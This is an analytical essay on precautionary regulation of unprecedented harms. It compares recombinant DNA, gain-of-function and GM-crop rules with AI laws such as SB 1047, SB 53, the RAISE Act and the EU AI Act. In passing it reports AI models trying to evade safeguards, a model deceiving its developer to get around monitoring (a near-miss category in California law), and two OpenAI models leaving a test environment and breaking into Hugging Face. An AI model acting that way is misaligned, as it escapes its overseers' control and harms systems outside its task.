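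Whether a demand for evidence favours rules against harms with precedents depends on what counts as evidence. If only recorded losses count, an agency can justify a rule against another attack like the anthrax letters more easily than a rule against an engineered epidemic or a loss of control, even if those would be far worse. If experiments count too, the difference is smaller, because testers can measure how often a model tries to evade its safeguards, although they cannot measure how often such attempts would end in catastrophe. A 2025 report on frontier AI policy for California's governor, which Bommasani helped to write, counts simulations and adversarial testing as evidence.

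Computer scientists argued in their newsletter, *AI Snake Oil*, that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson (2024) replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. He also thinks people can estimate the risk from precedents for its parts. AI systems already outperform people at many narrow tasks, some have pursued goals that their designers did not intend, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction.

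These precedents make the danger more credible, but estimating a probability from them takes a lot of judgement. Tokson's two main arguments are also hard to combine. If experts can estimate the risk of extinction at around 10 percent, as he suggests, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports a great deal of regulation and maximin is unnecessary. If they cannot, the 10 percent figure should not be relied on much.

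## How precautionary rules have fared

Governments have often imposed precautions before anyone could quantify the danger. In judging the results, it helps to ask whether the rule took effect and lasted, or whether a veto, a repeal or a court ended it. It also helps to ask whether later research or experience showed that the danger was real.

The answers can differ, since voters may keep a rule against a danger that turns out to be imaginary, and a governor may veto a rule when the danger is real. The second question is also harder to answer, because no harm occurs either when a precaution works or when the danger never existed. Even a false alarm does not prove that the precaution was a mistake. A family may be sensible to insure its house even if it pays premiums for thirty years and never has a fire.

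### Recombinant DNA

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread among people. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The scientists had no past accident to learn from and did not estimate how likely one was.

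The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976 and applied them to the institutions it funded. The guidelines slowed some work. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert went to a British military laboratory to try to make human insulin in bacteria, because the guidelines required more containment than Harvard could offer.

In 1979 NIH researchers reported that mice fed bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus did not become infected. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments from special precautions. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this research, so the original fear was largely a false alarm, and it delayed some scientists' work by a few years.

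The guidelines have nevertheless lasted for nearly fifty years. In August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural pathogens, and cuts paperwork for low-risk work. AI researchers often cite Asilomar as a model, but many of the scientists depended on NIH grants, so NIH could enforce the guidelines, and later loosen them, without new legislation. An AI regulator lacks that advantage because private companies pay for the most capable AI models.

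### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, so that scientists can study how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2014 American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and staff at one site found forgotten vials of smallpox. That October the government paused federal funding for such research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, according to the minutes of its biosecurity advisory board, NSABB (2016). The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but NIH later exempted ten.

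Unusually for a precaution of this kind, the government also commissioned a study of the risks and benefits, which the firm Gryphon Scientific carried out over eight months. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the project. The team quantified the risk of laboratory accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft or misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. It compared modified viruses with natural ones, but did not predict how often accidents would cause infections because the data on human error in laboratories were too poor.

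Such a comparison can rank experiments, but it does not give their net benefit. Suppose a modified virus is ten times as dangerous to work with as the natural one. The modification adds $9 million a year in expected losses if work on the natural virus carries an expected loss of $1 million a year, but $9 billion if that loss is $1 billion. Outsiders also had little time to check the analysis. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) noted that reviewers had less than a month for about a thousand pages, and therefore commented only on the chapter about accidents.

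The advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of the research needed extra oversight. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and required a special review for the riskiest projects. The pause therefore ended roughly as its designers intended, but the dispute continued and intensified with Covid-19, because some people suspect the virus came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about that, so later evidence has not settled whether the pause was justified.

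In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, one day before a stricter review policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect. The federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR) reports in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that a permanent policy replaced the Biden policy in July 2026.

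The new policy, United States Government (2026), bars federal money for research with a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Projects that might come close to the banned research can go ahead after an independent board reviews their risks and benefits. For the banned research itself, the policy simply states that the potential benefits "do not outweigh the potential risks". The 2025 suspension continues until agencies set up the new reviews and issue guidance, which is due by mid-January 2027.

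Microbiologists have objected to the breadth of the ban. Their professional society said the country should invest in safe facilities instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will confuse researchers. About half of the 40 projects that officials halted in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese site 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

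### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops between late 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals but did not rule on whether the crops were safe. Since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation for reasons such as farm policy or land use, without showing that a crop is harmful. Seventeen of the 28 countries then in the EU soon opted out for their whole territory. European farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

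The restrictions on GM crops have easily survived politically, although most of the evidence is against them. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects it had funded over 25 years and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sound evidence that food from existing GM crops was less safe to eat, but found that overuse of weedkillers on some GM crops had produced resistant weeds.

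The restrictions also had drawbacks. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe had grown GM versions of five major crops as widely as the United States, higher yields would have cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes a year, about 7.5 percent of the emissions from EU agriculture.

Few Europeans noticed such costs. Shops had plenty of food, livestock farmers could still import GM soya as feed, and many of the companies that lost sales were American. Many shoppers disliked GM food anyway. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to treat many gene-edited plants much like conventional ones, about fifteen years after the Commission's reassuring review. NIH, by contrast, had loosened its guidelines within a few years of getting comparable evidence.

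### How many alarms were false?

Critics of precaution often list scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked such claims for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They found 88 cases in the literature that someone had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected harm and later evidence showed the action was unnecessary. Four qualified: the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and measures against southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease.

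Hansen and Tickner judged that most of the other 84 were real risks, open scientific questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where avoiding one risk created another. This is a serious problem for people who use such lists, because opponents of regulation presumably chose the most embarrassing examples they could find.

But four in 88 is not the error rate of precautionary rules, because calculating that would require a list of all such rules, including the many that nobody has criticised. The method also makes a false alarm hard to confirm. Research can show that a chemical causes cancer more easily than it can show that the chemical is harmless, so whether a rule was unnecessary may remain unknown for decades. Critics such as Sunstein would count a precaution that creates a new danger as a failure, whereas Hansen and Tickner put such cases in a separate category. No list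 can include the products that rules stopped people from developing.

The number of false alarms also matters less than the money spent on them and the harm they cause. In 1976 the US government spent about $135 million to vaccinate more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and roughly 450 of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. An epidemic like the one in 1918 would have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans. A government could rationally accept many false alarms of that size to avoid missing one such epidemic.

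### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and pay for yearly outside audits. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from causes such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on infrastructure. The definition also included such harm caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its acts would be crimes when committed by a person. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

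Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain and offered no figures. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did some academics, who feared it would discourage companies from publishing models for others to modify.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and did not argue that the danger was unproven. He objected mainly that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, so it would apply strict standards to harmless uses of large models and miss small models that might be just as dangerous. He said this could give the public a false sense of security. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

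Later events partly supported his objection. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a highly capable model and said its final training run had cost less than $6 million. But the law Newsom signed a year later also selects models by the number of computing operations, using the same threshold, so his stated reason cannot fully explain why one bill failed and the other succeeded. The costs and legal risks for developers probably mattered too.

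### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

The later law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The legislature's 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and it applies from January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes both laws, and a newer one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. It recommends starting with mandatory transparency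 because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The two laws define a catastrophic risk in nearly the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Bot Mutiny's *NY RAISE Act* (2026) lists the ways this can happen under New York's law. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might also carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or cause the harm by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

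Legislators thus put loss of control next to misuse and gave both the same threshold, which determines the risks a developer must plan for. The threshold specifies a minimum size of harm but no probability, so it is not an estimate of expected loss. It is also inconsistent across types of harm. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths are worth $500 million, half the threshold for property damage.

A repeat of the anthrax letters with an AI model's help would probably not count as a catastrophe, because the original attack had 22 victims and cost about $320 million to clean up. The Tokyo sarin attack would probably count because of the number of serious injuries. NotPetya might not, because much of the documented loss came from lost sales rather than property damage.

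Incident reports could eventually supply some of the missing data on loss of control. California and New York both require developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury. California's law also covers some near misses, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. New York allows 72 hours for a report, and California normally allows 15 days. Bot Mutiny notes that New York's reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

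These laws are cheap for the companies they cover. New York fines developers up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Neither law depends on a break-even calculation, but suppose that complying costs ten developers $1 million a year each. The laws would then break even if they lowered the yearly probability of a $1 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, or that of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 0.001 points.

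Governor Hochul said in September 2026 that New York could require further safeguards, such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office that would oversee them had only just made its first full-time hire.

### The European duties for the most capable models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

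The code of practice that explains these duties was due in May 2025 and appeared in July. Developers may sign it to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must always assess four systemic risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

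It comes closer than the American laws to providing the inputs for a cost-benefit analysis, because signatories must estimate how probable and how severe each harm is. But they may give these estimates in words, and they set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. One developer could call its risk of losing control of a model "low" and another could put it at 1 in 10,000, and a regulator could not add up or compare the two.

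Many of the remaining duties concern how a company organises itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission's digital department (DG CNECT) in October 2026, covers a single commitment. Developers must assign people to oversee, own, monitor and check each risk, give them enough money and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". Other safety-critical industries have similar practices, but nobody can yet measure how much they lower the chance of losing control of an AI system.

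The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. On August 2, 2026, it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, about a hundred times the maximum in New York. Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

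The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, but left these powers on schedule. The high-risk duties will now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Yicai. The EU thus delayed its rules on harms for which data exist and kept its timetable for rules on catastrophic harms. This is evidence against the idea that unprecedented harms always get lower priority than harms with precedents. However, the high-risk rules affect far more companies, and they depended on technical standards that were late.

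In July 2026, just before the new powers began, two OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, as OpenAI confirmed. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The break-in supports the decision to name loss of control in law, since a mild version of the danger did occur, but it gives little reason to think the reporting duties work.

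Limited staff may be part of the reason. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement.

### Could Washington override the states?

The American state laws could still fail the political test, because Congress can pre-empt them with a federal law that replaces or suspends them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

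House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the pre-emption as covering AI development, which would probably include the core of SB 53 and RAISE. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

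Congress had not passed any such law by early December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the group argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue for now but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Such a standard might replace the state laws with stricter or weaker rules.

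### Proposals to stop development

Some campaigners want governments to ban the most dangerous AI systems. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Work on other advanced systems would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules, and developers would then need the department's approval to release those systems. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

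The ban's effect depends heavily on how it defines superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A court might decide that the first criterion already applies to some existing models. The summary contains no estimate of what the pause would cost or how much risk it would remove.

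Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans then controlled. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Democratic majority may be more receptive, but President Trump could veto the bill, and Uuk notes that he has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax".

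Other opponents have turned to the courts. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). As evidence, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. Bot Mutiny reports in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and alleges five unlawful practices, including developing AI that improves itself. A day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

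Going to court could still require a cost-benefit comparison. When California judges decide whether a business practice is unfair, some weigh its usefulness against the harm it does. If they took that approach here, they would have to compare AI's benefits with a catastrophe whose probability is disputed, without an impact assessment to consult.

### What the survivors have in common

The table compares the measures whose political fate is known.

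| Measure | Time limit | Burden | Hazard | Political result | Later evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | None, but NIH could revise them | Moderate, then light | Specific experiments | In force for nearly 50 years, much looser | Mostly reassuring |
| Gain-of-function pause | Until a new review system | Heavy for a few projects | Certain viruses | Ended in 2017; a stricter policy followed | Disputed |
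| EU crop restrictions | None | Heavy for seed companies | Broad | In force | Mostly reassuring |
| SB 1047 | None | Fairly heavy | Listed catastrophes | Newsom vetoed it | Too early to tell |
| SB 53 | None | Light | Listed catastrophes | In force | Too early to tell |
| RAISE Act | None | Light | Listed catastrophes | Starts in January 2027 | Too early to tell |
| EU systemic-risk duties | None | Moderate | Four named risks | In force | Too early to tell |

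Whether a measure named a specific hazard does not explain whether it survived. SB 1047 carefully specified the catastrophes it covered and failed, while the EU's broad crop restrictions lasted. Time limits do not explain survival either, since only the gain-of-function pause was meant to be temporary.

A light burden seems to better explain why some precautionary rules survive. SB 1047 and SB 53 had the same lead sponsor, went to the same governor and addressed much the same dangers, but only SB 53, the less burdensome bill, became law. RAISE also became law after losing its strictest provision. In 1977, American regulators proposed banning saccharin after tests on rats, but Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. In all three cases, disclosure requirements replaced a ban or strict controls, though the danger had not changed.

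These comparisons are imperfect. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, Newsom received an expert report that recommended transparency, and AI companies became more worried about having to follow different rules in every state. The crop restrictions also show that a costly measure can last if the people who bear the cost have little influence or do not notice it, so who bears the cost may matter as much as its size.

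Seven cases are too few to separate the possible causes of success and failure. Only one measure in the table, SB 1047, failed, so anything peculiar to it will look like a reason for failure, including the timing of Newsom's decision weeks before a presidential election. The table also covers only famous cases and leaves out proposals that died unnoticed in committee, so the real failure rate is probably much higher than one in seven.

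Making a rule easy to revise seems to matter more for correcting its mistakes than for whether it survives. NIH could change its guidelines alone, and did soon after the evidence changed. The EU needed agreement among national governments and the Parliament, and kept its crop restrictions long after its own research had weakened the case for them. But easy revision can make policy unstable. American rules on gain-of-function research have changed direction several times since 2014, often with a new administration and without decisive new evidence.

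A rule that costs little may also last because it has little effect. Saccharin carried a warning label for 23 years, until scientists had established that the tumours it caused in rats came from a process that does not occur in people.
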